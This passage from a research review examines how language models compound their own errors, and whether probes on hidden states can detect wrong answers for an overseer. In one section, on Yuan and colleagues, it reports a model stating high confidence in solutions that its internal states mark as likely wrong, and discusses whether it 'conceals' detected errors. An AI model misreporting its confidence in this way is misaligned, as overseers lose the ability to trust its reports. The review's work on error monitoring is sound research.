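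The argument is weak for pretraining on general text. That text contains many errors, and the model wrote none of it, so the model can't learn from it to trust its own words more than other text. The argument is much stronger for fine-tuning, where companies select or edit the example responses for quality and special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's. If the user's messages contain mistakes and the assistant's never do, a good predictor will learn that difference. The examples then don't show what follows a wrong sum in the assistant's part of a conversation, and the closest pattern in them is to continue as if the sum were right.

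Premise 3 is therefore false for general text and close to true for fine-tuning on flawless examples. A company could change the second case by adding examples that contain a mistake and its correction, without altering the softmax. Reinforcement learning also changes the prefixes, because the model writes complete responses, as in Ranzato and colleagues' method, and continues from its own errors. If a response recovers from a wrong step and earns a reward for its final answer, training makes that recovery more likely. But a response that reaches the right answer without acknowledging the error earns the same reward, unless the grader also checks the steps.

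## What happens after a mistake enters the text

Exposure bias concerns every prefix a model writes for itself, with or without mistakes. Self-conditioning is the effect of a model's own earlier output, including its mistakes, on what it writes next. If mistakes lead to more mistakes, LeCun's formula is too optimistic in one respect, because it gives every token the same risk of error regardless of what came before.

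Errors tend to cluster, but a cluster doesn't show that one error caused another. Suppose a model writes a biography of a little-known chemist, wrongly gives Lyon as the birthplace, and then names the wrong school. The model may have learned so little about this chemist that it would have gotten the school wrong anyway. The false birthplace may also have led to the wrong school, since a school in Lyon is a sensible guess for someone born there. Or the uncertainty about the birthplace may have been lost. Before the model wrote "Lyon", its probability was spread over several cities, but afterward it continues as if Lyon were certain, so it neither hedges nor corrects the error.

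Only the false premise and the loss of doubt are forms of self-conditioning. An experimenter can separate their effects from those of a hard topic by changing the earlier text and keeping the later question the same.

### False claims that the model can reject

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions were whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95 percent of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on 60 percent of the questions and GPT-4 on 83 percent, and they usually followed a wrong answer with a false justification. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime and factored it as 13 × 745.

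The researchers then asked each model, in a new session, about every false claim it had made, for instance whether 9677 is divisible by 13. On average across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. ChatGPT rejected 97 percent of its invented flight connections but only 37 percent of its wrong factorizations.

These results support the false-premise explanation. Once a model has written that 9677 is not prime, any factorization that fits this answer is false, even if the model can recognize the error when asked separately. But by design, wrong answers to these questions have no true justification, so the questions are a poor guide to how often errors spread in ordinary text. The percentages also cover only false claims, so they don't measure how often the models would have rejected true ones. Still, the results show that in a new session,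 a model can often report an error that it did not report while defending its answer.

Asking the models to think step by step reduced the error rate to 9 percent for ChatGPT and 4 percent for GPT-4. The models could then work through a question that takes several steps instead of settling it in one token. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, 55 still contained a claim that the model rejected in a new session. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes the same pattern in newer reasoning models, which sometimes misstate a fact partway through their reasoning even though they have the relevant knowledge.

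### Errors planted in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested self-conditioning more directly by planting errors. The prompt gives the model a list of words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model in the main test, which has 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of the tasks by turn 15.

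The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The additions were equally hard whatever the history contained, so a hard topic can't explain the drop. The researchers also counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so a false premise doesn't explain the drop well either.

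A better explanation may be that a history full of wrong sums is evidence that the next sum will be wrong too. The ideal predictor of human text described in the previous section would likewise predict more mistakes from a careless writer. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to how models learn a task from examples in the prompt, and suggest that both come from producing the most likely continuation.

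Planted errors lowered accuracy even in models of more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern, or that it may help that the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history. The reasoning did not refer to earlier answers, so the models may have avoided the effect by ignoring the errors rather than by noticing them.

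Prompting was less effective than this training. Gemma3 models told to think step by step still got worse as the researchers planted more errors. Telling Gemma3 to recheck the previous total helped at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window. Showing the model only its most recent turns also helped. This was possible because the task requires only the latest total.

### How much the topic explains

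In ordinary factual writing, planted errors have a much smaller effect. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5 percent in 100-word biographies to 90.5 percent in 500-word ones. To test whether early errors caused the drop, they made the first sentence of each biography false, for instance by altering a birth date, and let the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell only from 92.0 to 91.5 percent, and accuracy over all the later sentences rose slightly.

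They found more support for what they call facts exhaustion, in which a model uses its most reliable facts first and is left with less certain ones. Responses that covered two parts of a person's life in 200 words each were 2 to 3 points more accurate than those that spent 400 words on one part. This is a version of the hard-topic explanation, in which the topic gets harder as the text goes on. But the planted errors were a mild test, because little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth.

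Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found a similar result in conversations made up of trivia questions on related topics. In three open models, a wrong answer was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely after a wrong answer than after a right one. The difference was 14 points on one set of questions and 2 on the other for GPT-5, and 10 and 4 for Claude Opus 4.5. The effect faded when the researchers shuffled the topics. When they compared one Llama model's answers to the same question after right and wrong answers, the difference was only about 3 points, so most of the clustering of wrong answers in these conversations probably comes from the questions.

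### Do errors spread faster in larger models?

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that self-conditioning matters more as models grow. The study covers eleven models from the Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion), and OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion) families. None reasoned before answering. They wrote biographies for the FActScore benchmark, answered open-ended questions from LongFact++, and described things from WildHallucinations that real chatbot users had asked about. Claude, another language model, then checked each claim against web searches or a fixed collection of web pages. Chakrabarti calls the unsupported claims fabrications.

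On LongFact++, the smallest Qwen3 model fabricated about 63 percent of its claims at the start of a response, and the largest fabricated 11 percent. By the end, these rates had risen by 14 percent and 153 percent of their starting values, which implies final rates of about 72 percent and 28 percent. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable, but the largest model had a lower rate than the smallest at both the start and the end. In percentage points, the rate rose most for the 4-billion-parameter model, by 23, compared with 17 for the largest.

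The same caution applies to the main evidence that fabrications lead to more fabrications. Chakrabarti compared the fabrication rate among claims that follow a fabrication with the rate among claims that follow a supported claim. The comparison covers only responses that contain both kinds of claim, to limit the influence of hard topics.

| Qwen3 model | After a supported claim | After a fabrication | Ratio | Difference |
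|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio rises steadily with model size, but the difference hardly changes from 1.7 billion parameters upward. The smallest model's ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, because its denominator was 74 percent and a rate can't exceed 100 percent. The largest of these models also produced the fewest fabrications after an earlier one. A response with both kinds of claim can still move from well-known facts to obscure ones, so the table doesn't establish that the first error caused the second.

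### Bias, variance and the loss of doubt

To look for a cause, Chakrabarti compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of a stronger reference model, usually a larger one from the same family. Let $p_M(x)$ be the model's probability for token $x$ and $p_O(x)$ the reference model's. Their disagreement about that token is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

Averaged over tokens drawn from the smaller model, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

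$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathrm{KL}(p_M, p_O)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The first part is the squared bias. The bias is the average disagreement, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second part is the variance, which measures how much the disagreement differs between tokens and which Chakrabarti calls risk. Neither is the same as the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its own probability over the candidates. Two cases with only two possible tokens show how they can come apart:

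| Model's probabilities | Reference model's probabilities | Entropy | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 1.21 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99999, 0.00001 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.47 |

In the second case, the model and the reference model both give the likely token nearly all the probability. Nearly all the squared disagreement comes from the other token, to which the model gives a thousand times the reference model's probability. In the Qwen3 models, the squared bias and the variance both shrank with model size, but the squared bias shrank faster, so the variance's share of the total rose from 31 percent at 1.7 billion parameters to 49 percent at 14 billion.

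The entropy, the bias and the spread of the disagreement (the square root of its variance) all jumped at the start of a response's first fabrication. The entropy fell halfway back within one token, while the bias took about 3 tokens and the spread took 3 to 5. This difference in speed is the best evidence for the loss-of-doubt explanation. In the chemist's biography, the model would be unsure as it began to name a city and confident again one token later, even though the stronger model would still disagree.

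The error may not have caused the change. The first token of a name is usually harder to predict than the rest, so entropy would probably fall just as quickly after the start of a correct name, but the half-lives cover only fabrications. Entropy also fell only part of the way back, settling 11 to 45 percent above its level before the fabrication, while the spread settled at most 9 percent above its own earlier level. When Chakrabarti used DeepSeek-V3, a model from another family, as the reference, entropy still fell fastest, but the bias and the spread lost half of their jumps in about 1 to 3 tokens.

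Chakrabarti also tried to prevent fabrications by reducing the variance while the model wrote. The stronger model ran alongside. Where its preferred token was unusually improbable under the smaller model, a program replaced the smaller model's probabilities for two tokens with

$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average disagreement. A larger $\lambda$ takes more probability away from tokens whose disagreement is far from that average, and the program sets $\nu$ so that the average stays the same. Across six models from the three families, this adjustment removed 35 to 74 percent of the fabrications in the rest of the response. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the rate fell from 35 to 13 percent. Responses kept about the same length and number of claims.

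The effect is large, but for four of the six models it was measured on only 20 to 23 responses each, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. In those four models, settings meant to increase the variance did not help, which supports the idea that variance is the cause. But the program used the stronger model's probabilities to decide which tokens to suppress, so some of the improvement may come from that model's better knowledge. Chakrabarti therefore describes the result as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve, not a usable way to generate text.

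A second version changed only the tokens between two consecutive fabrications and prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second ones. This is weaker evidence because Chakrabarti selected texts that already had a second fabrication, so any change that made the model write a different claim would have removed some of them. In the earlier table, the 8-billion-parameter model followed a fabrication with a supported claim half the time. The intervention produced a supported claim in 33 to 39 percent of cases, although the selected texts may have been harder than average.

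### Is the failure invisible to the model?

Chakrabarti concludes that the failure is "invisible to the model itself", partly from a test of semantic entropy, a method for detecting fabrications that measures how much several responses to the same prompt differ in meaning. Chakrabarti sampled 25 responses per prompt and used a separate model to decide whether each one supported, contradicted or left open the claim under test. An even split among these three options gives high semantic entropy, which is a warning sign of fabrication.

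Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower for fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than for the first one. The later fabrications were also nearly four times as common, so semantic entropy was a weaker signal of error where most of the errors were.

But all 25 responses started from the original prompt rather than from the first error, so the test can't show that the error removed the model's doubt. A later claim may have low entropy because nearly all the fresh responses omit the detail it describes, and so neither support nor contradict it. Testing for lost doubt would require sampling continuations of the same text with and without the error. A lower score also doesn't make an error undetectable, because detection depends on how true claims in the same position score.

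The rest of the case is a mathematical argument that the variance can't be calculated from the smaller model's probabilities alone, because it depends on the reference model's probabilities. This is correct, but it is equally true of any comparison with a second model. It doesn't rule out predicting the variance, and at the start of a fabrication the model's entropy rises along with the variance.

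The argument also doesn't cover hidden states, which can differ even when they produce the same next-token probabilities. One of those differences could mark an earlier error, and researchers can test for this with probes.

Disagreement with a stronger model is also an imperfect sign of error, because both models may make the same mistake or the smaller one may be right. Chakrabarti fitted a statistical model that uses only this disagreement to pick out suspicious tokens. It separated unsupported from supported text with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1.

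After a first fabrication, then, a model's output probabilities may be of little use for detecting the next one. The evidence doesn't show that the model fails to encode the error, and Zhang and colleagues found that models can often report such errors in a new session.

### Larger models and agents

Nobody seems to have repeated Chakrabarti's measurements on large models that reason before answering, but other studies have looked at how errors spread in such models. *HalluHard* (2026) tested leading models on 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and coding. Hallucinations became more common in later turns, which the paper attributes to the spread of earlier errors. Reasoning reduced hallucinations, but more reasoning did not always reduce them further.

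Removing a model's earlier replies can improve its later ones. Doing so raised the accuracy of six models that answer questions about videos by 2 to 12 points in *The Cost of Conversation* (2026). *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) estimates that models rely too heavily on their own past replies in about 14 percent of turns in real conversations. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that a model auditing a conversation also tends to follow the assistant's earlier reasoning if it can see that reasoning. This is a good reason to check claims in a new session, as Zhang and colleagues did.

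However, LeCun's assumption that errors are never undone is false for current agents. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that in tasks where an agent made more than one error, agents recovered from 57 percent of the later errors without help. Agents completed 60 percent of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18 percent when they recovered from only some, and 21 percent when they recovered from none.

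An error in the history can even be useful, because the agent can see from it that something needs fixing. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, paused agents at 319 points where they had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. In one version, the researchers left the error in the history and added a note that pointed it out and gave the right value. The new agents got 66 percent of the next few entries right, compared with 51 percent after a note with no information.

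In another version, the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the plan. Accuracy fell from 50 percent with the original history to 44 percent. The right value was visible in both versions, but only the note made clear that the plan was still wrong. In the running-total task, replacing wrong answers with right ones helped because the answers existed only in the text. But an agent's mistakes can also change files, bookings or databases, and deleting the record of a mistake doesn't undo those changes.

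## Error signals inside the model

An agent can react to an error that is visible in its history. Premise 4 also covers mistakes that aren't identified in the text, and holds that a model's hidden states don't encode them. The earlier premises give this claim little support, because normalization happens after the network has computed its hidden states.

### Before the softmax

Suppose the hidden state after "72 + 45 = 127" consists of four numbers: 2, 1, 0 and 1. The output layer uses the first three as logits and ignores the fourth, which is 1 after a wrong sum and 0 after a right one. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 whether the fourth number is 1 or 0. The hidden state therefore encodes the mistake, but the next-token probabilities don't depend on the number that encodes it.

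The fourth number can still affect later text. When a transformer processes a new token, its attention layers use vectors that the network computed at earlier positions, not the probabilities it produced there. The softmax only helps to choose the next token. A wrong sum could therefore alter the hidden states and change what the model writes ten tokens later.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, state the general rule in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the correct answer, $H$ the hidden state and $Y$ the token the model picks. Since $Y$ depends on $C$ only through $H$,

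$$I(C; Y) \le I(C; H)$$

The output can contain less information about the correct answer than the hidden state does, but never more. This limit doesn't show whether the hidden state contains anything useful. An ideal predictor of human text would have to encode errors, but a real model may not, so researchers have to test whether it does.

### How a probe works, and what can fool it

To train a probe, researchers have a model solve a few hundred problems and label each solution 1 if its final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. They save the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and position, often the last token of the solution, and fit a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

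$$p(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes as close as possible to the labels. The language model itself doesn't change. The researchers then test the probe on new problems, usually by its AUROC, the share of wrong–right pairs in which the wrong solution gets the higher score. If three wrong solutions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the order is correct in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

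A high AUROC on new problems shows that the hidden states contain information that predicts wrong answers, but the model may not use that information. A probe on the four-number hidden state would score a perfect 1 even if no later layer used the fourth number.

A probe may also score well by recognizing hard problems rather than mistakes, since hidden states contain information about the problem. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 easy problems and 30 of 100 hard ones. A detector that flags every hard problem and no easy one would have an AUROC of 0.81 without looking at any solution.

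Some probes predict failure before the model has written anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of the prompt achieved an AUROC of 0.88 in predicting whether the model's program would pass its tests, compared with 0.66 for prompt length. The probe was forecasting failure, not detecting an existing error. Such a forecast could reflect how hard humans find a problem or the model's own chance of solving it, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) separates the two. Hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted human difficulty regardless of the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, but predicted the model's own success less well the longer it reasoned.

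A probe can also use length as a shortcut. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that a model got 61 percent of a set of school math answers right with a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94 percent of its readable answers were right. Many of the "wrong" solutions had been cut off by the token limit, and a probe can detect that a solution is unfinished without detecting whether its math is correct. Kirin also checked a test on logic questions in which the probe was given everything before the line marked "final answer". In 56 percent of cases the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe may have been checking an answer instead of predicting one.

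The best control for difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. Kirin did this with a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. After 48 tokens of reasoning, with no answer stated yet, a probe had an AUROC of 0.76, while token probabilities gave 0.52, close to guessing. On further questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the hidden states, so difficulty may explain much of the probe's success. But it can't explain all of it, because in 73 pairs of answers to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74 percent of the time. A separate language model that Kirin fine-tuned to judge the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, which means much of the signal was also in the words.

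### Right answers behind wrong outputs

Arithmetic allows a sharper test, because a probe can look for the correct answer instead of a general sign of failure. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave sums of two three-digit numbers to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that writes numbers one digit at a time. They trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. Some probes were trained to predict the first digit the model would write, and others to predict the correct first digit. The researchers chose 800 sums so that the model got about half of them wrong.

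Both kinds of probe were right more than 90 percent of the time in the last layers. Even if the correct-digit probe missed only on sums that the model got wrong, it would still have found the correct digit in about four out of five of those sums. Probes that placed the digits along a line failed, but one that arranged them in a circle did about as well as a small neural network. The circular probe uses two learned vectors to project the hidden state onto a plane and converts the angle $\theta$ of the resulting point into a digit, $10\theta/2\pi$, so an angle of 108 degrees stands for 3.

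Both numbers are in the prompt, so a flexible probe that can find them in the hidden state might learn to do the addition itself. To check for this, Sun and colleagues looked at the fifth of the model's 26 layers, where probes could already identify single digits of the two numbers with 88 to 100 percent accuracy. Probes could read the correct sum only in much later layers, so they seem to depend on computation the network does in between. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the network probably holds partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe refines and the output layer sometimes fails to use.

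A disagreement between the two predicted digits can signal an error. Detectors built this way, or trained directly on whether the model was right, reached more than 90 percent accuracy on plain sums and 80 to 90 percent on addition steps within solutions to word problems. Detectors trained only on plain sums still reached about 85 percent on the word problems. In a trial on 685 steps, one detector flagged 200, of which 178 were real errors. However, the detectors check only the first digit, so they would miss the wrong sum in the hall problem, because 117 and 127 both start with 1.

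Karim and colleagues found a similar gap in a task that needs no calculation. A prompt assigns "apple" to one name and "banana" to another, adds hundreds of tokens of filler, and then asks which word belongs to the first of the two names. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, answered only 20 percent of these questions correctly. In most of its errors, it named another of the roughly 50 candidate words. A linear probe on the last layer recovered the right word in 74 percent of those cases, compared with 2 percent for random guessing. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe recovered the right word in 39 percent of such cases.

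The softmax can't cause these errors, because it never changes which candidate has the highest score. The probe and the output layer both compute weighted sums from the last layer, and the output layer's weights give the wrong word the highest score. When Karim and colleagues repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 at a filler length of 1,024 tokens. The result shows that the model can follow the instruction when the relevant word is nearby, but an overseer would have to know the correct assignment to use this repair.

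### Predicting that a whole solution is wrong

A long solution has no single digit to look for, so researchers have to train probes on whether the answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied open models that often reach several intermediate answers, starting over with words like "wait" or "alternatively". They split the reasoning at these words and trained a small probe on the hidden state at the end of each stretch that contained an answer. The probe's AUROC was over 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, but only 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. On another set of math problems, probing the same 8-billion-parameter model was 79 percent accurate once the answer was complete and about 65 percent accurate a tenth of the way there. The probe did much worse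 on a related model without reasoning training.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, make the strongest claim of this kind, that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in them. They trained a probe on 100 competition math problems and compared it with other signals on 200 new ones, all solved by Qwen2.5-3B:

| Signal | AUROC |
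|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.95 |
| Agreement among five sampled solutions | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the solution | 0.68 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.67 |

The model rated its confidence at 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. One wrong solution multiplied a herd's daily milk production by 30 to get the weekly total. The model rated its confidence in that solution at 5, while the probe put the chance of an error at 93 percent.

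Yuan and colleagues also report that the hidden state after the first step of a solution already predicts failure, with an AUROC of 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.63 to 0.84). They measured this on a different set of only 89 problems, where the probe for complete solutions scored 0.80, compared with 0.95 on the larger set. The first step is thus nearly as informative as the whole solution on the small set, but we can't infer from these results how informative it would be on the larger one.

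Since a classifier based on the words of the first step scored only 0.59, Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals what it has detected. This seems too strong, because their classifier used only word frequencies, and Kirin's fine-tuned language model shows that a more capable model can find much more in a text. A signal after the first step may also predict a later error rather than detect an existing one, since many solutions go wrong only after that step.

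The results for other models vary widely. On new problems, the AUROC was 0.72 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.74 for one with 7 billion, 0.81 for a Llama model and 0.85 for a small reasoning model. The highest figure, 0.98 for a 72-billion-parameter model, comes from cross-validation on the same 100 problems used to choose the best layer. That model solved only 33 percent of the problems, while the 7-billion-parameter one solved 62 percent. The limit of 512 tokens may have cut off many of the larger model's solutions, and those would be easy to recognize as failures.

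To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions. The probe scored the wrong ones higher by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations in three of four models, and by only 0.13 in the fourth. If the scores follow a bell curve, a wrong solution would score above a right one about two times in three in the first three models. For Qwen2.5-3B, that would be an AUROC of about 0.65 within a problem, compared with 0.95 across problems. In the reasoning model, the right solutions scored slightly higher, but with only 14 mixed problems this could easily be chance.

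So the hidden states do seem to contain something about the particular solution. Much of the 0.95 may still come from recognizing hard problems.

### Trying to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to make the model more accurate with the help of the probe, in four ways. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, as percentages of problems solved:

| Attempt | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
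| Push hidden states away from the probe's "error" direction | 53 | 47 to 56 |
| Sample 12 solutions and keep the one with the best probe score | 56 (random choice) | 62 |
| Ask the model to revise its solution | 60 | 57 |
| Blend in equal parts hidden states from a right solution | 65 | 0 |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it tracks errors but can't correct them. The blending experiment is weak evidence for this. Mixing the activations of two different texts probably disrupts everything the network is computing, so the collapse to zero reveals little about the error signal in particular.

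The test with 12 samples is more informative because all 12 solutions address the same problem, so a probe that mainly recognizes hard problems can't use difficulty to choose among them. This is consistent with the results, in which the probe beat random choice by 6 points here but did 2 points worse than random choice on the 7-billion-parameter model. Choosing the most common of the 12 answers solved 75 percent of the problems without using hidden states.

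Other researchers did find uses for such a signal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues stopped the reasoning once their probe assigned high confidence to an intermediate answer, which cut token use by up to 24 percent without lowering accuracy. When Kirin used a probe to withhold the least promising 30 percent of answers, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.2 points. Kirin's attempts to improve the answers themselves all failed, as did those of Yuan and colleagues. These failures matter less to an overseer than to an engineer trying to improve the model, since a warning of an error can be useful even if it doesn't help the model fix it.

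### A much larger test

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, October 2026) casts doubt on the size of the signal. The study collected 144,000 attempts at about 36,000 hard math problems from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its main probe follows the hidden states through all the steps of an attempt and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. The study compared this probe with a classifier that uses eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks and where the final answer appears.

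| AUROC | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Classifier on text features | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Probe after removing the effects of length, difficulty and three similar variables | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The probe's lead over the text classifier is too consistent to be chance, but it is smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for claiming that a probe uses information in the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the hidden states do contribute something, but far less than the contrast between 0.95 and 0.68 suggests. This evaluation used different problems and models from Yuan and colleagues', but it covers over 100,000 attempts on problems the probe had not seen, compared with their 200.

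Subhnil and colleagues also asked what kind of failure the probe catches. They restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. This sorts the failures into three kinds. The last column gives the share in which the probe still put the chance of a correct answer at 50 percent or more:

| Kind of failure (8-billion-parameter model) | Share of failures | Missed by the probe |
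|---|---|---|
| Restarts almost never succeed, even from the beginning | 53% | 80% |
| Success is possible at first, until one step ruins the attempt | 38% | 81% |
| Success remains possible to the end | 9% | 47% |

These miss rates look worse than an AUROC of 0.81 would suggest, partly because only about 17 percent of all attempts failed. With so few failures, a well-calibrated probe will seldom put the chance of success below one half. An overseer who wanted to catch more failures could set the threshold above one half and accept more false alarms.

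In 76 percent of comparisons, the probe gives a better score to an attempt that one step has ruined than to one that could still succeed, and moving the cutoff wouldn't change that order. Length, answer position, difficulty and the chance of success at the start don't fully explain this. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states, partly using the success rates of the restarts, and it reversed the order. The first probe's misses therefore depend on how they trained it, and don't show that the information is absent.

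### Finding the step that ruined it

An overseer would also like to know where a solution went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues define the fatal step through the chance of recovery. Let $v_t$ be the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from the end of step $t$. For a failed attempt with $T$ steps, the best chance from step $t$ onward is

$$v^*_t = \max_{t \le u \le T} v_u$$

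and the fatal step is the first one, after the start, at which $v^*_t$ is 0.1 or less. The maximum allows for attempts that look lost for a while and then recover.

Fatal steps tend to come late, about 70 to 75 percent of the way through. The researchers therefore compared their probes with a baseline of always guessing the step at a fixed fraction of the attempt's length, regardless of content. For an attempt with steps numbered 0 to 20, a fraction of 0.75 gives step 15. A guess counted as correct if it fell within two steps of the fatal one, which is a generous margin because each step has at least 400 tokens.

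In the smaller model, the rule succeeded in 46.9 percent of 2,289 attempts. A probe trained to find the fatal step averaged 46.3 percent and didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. In the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe trained to predict the chance of recovery, which reached 43 percent, compared with 50 percent for the rule. Averaging five probes for the smaller model beat the rule by 2.6 points, but only under one of two training settings.

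That small success suggests that the hidden states contain some information about location. The labels are also noisy because they rest on few restarts. Two sets of restarts led to different kinds of failure being assigned to 84 of the 815 attempts they shared. Because the stored data was misaligned, the vector meant to represent an attempt's last step came from an earlier step about half of the time. A better probe or cleaner data might improve the results.

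An overseer who wants an alarm while the model is still writing faces a more basic obstacle. Suppose the model has wrongly written 72 + 45 = 127 as step 3 of the hall problem. It goes back to check the sum in 10 percent of attempts, and 80 percent of those attempts end with the right answer. Without a check, none do. The chance of success after step 3 is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is below the threshold.

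Two attempts that both fail can have different fatal steps. In one, the model goes straight on to 150 − 127, the chance of success falls to zero, and step 3 is the fatal step. In the other, the model begins a check at step 4, which raises the chance to 0.8, but makes a mistake in the check at step 5. Step 5 is then the fatal step, because the attempt could still have succeeded until then. The text and hidden states are the same in both attempts through step 3, so no probe limited to them can determine whether step 3 will be fatal.

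Subhnil and colleagues prove that a prefix determines $v^*_t$ exactly only if $v^*_t$ is the same for all failed attempts that share the prefix. They didn't measure how much it varies, and they say that the theorem doesn't explain their results. They trained their probe to find the fatal step from the complete attempt, and the chances of success along a complete attempt determine which step was fatal.

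The first *false* step is an easier target in principle, because whether 72 + 45 is 127 doesn't depend on what the model writes next. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, trained a network to find the first false step from the hidden states of a whole solution. Its accuracy was 93 percent on one collection of math solutions but 34 percent on another, where a simple measure of uncertainty in the next-token probabilities reached 46 percent. When they trained it on one language model's hidden states and tested it on another's, accuracy fell from about 75 percent to between 27 and 35 percent. A second version transferred well, but it requires knowing in advance which steps are correct, so it can't be used as a detector.

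Premise 4 is false as a general claim about encoding. Small next-token models can hold the correct digit or word in their hidden states while they write a wrong one. In long solutions, the hidden states predict a wrong final answer better than chance, even after controls for difficulty. It is uncertain how much this adds to an overseer's careful reading of the text, but the best evidence points to a small gain. Probes locate errors well in isolated sums but not yet reliably in free-form reasoning. None of these experiments covers errors that exist only at the level of the whole output, like the over-budget travel plan that Manchingal and colleagues had in mind.

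## Correcting an error: why models fix a user's mistake and not their own

A model that writes 72 + 45 = 127 and continues to "23 guests" may be unable to find the mistake, or it may be able to find it but fail to correct it. Inability would call for a more capable model, while a failure to act might need only different training or even a different prompt. ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected many of their own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them in a new session. This suggests a failure to act, but the researchers changed the question as well as the setting.

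### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, keeps the mistake the same and changes whose it seems to be. Using the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, Tsui puts a wrong solution either in the user's message, so that the model replies to it, or at the start of the model's own turn, so that the model continues it as if it were its own. Let $a_{\text{user}}$ and $a_{\text{own}}$ be the shares of questions on which the model still reaches the right final answer. Then

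$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}$$

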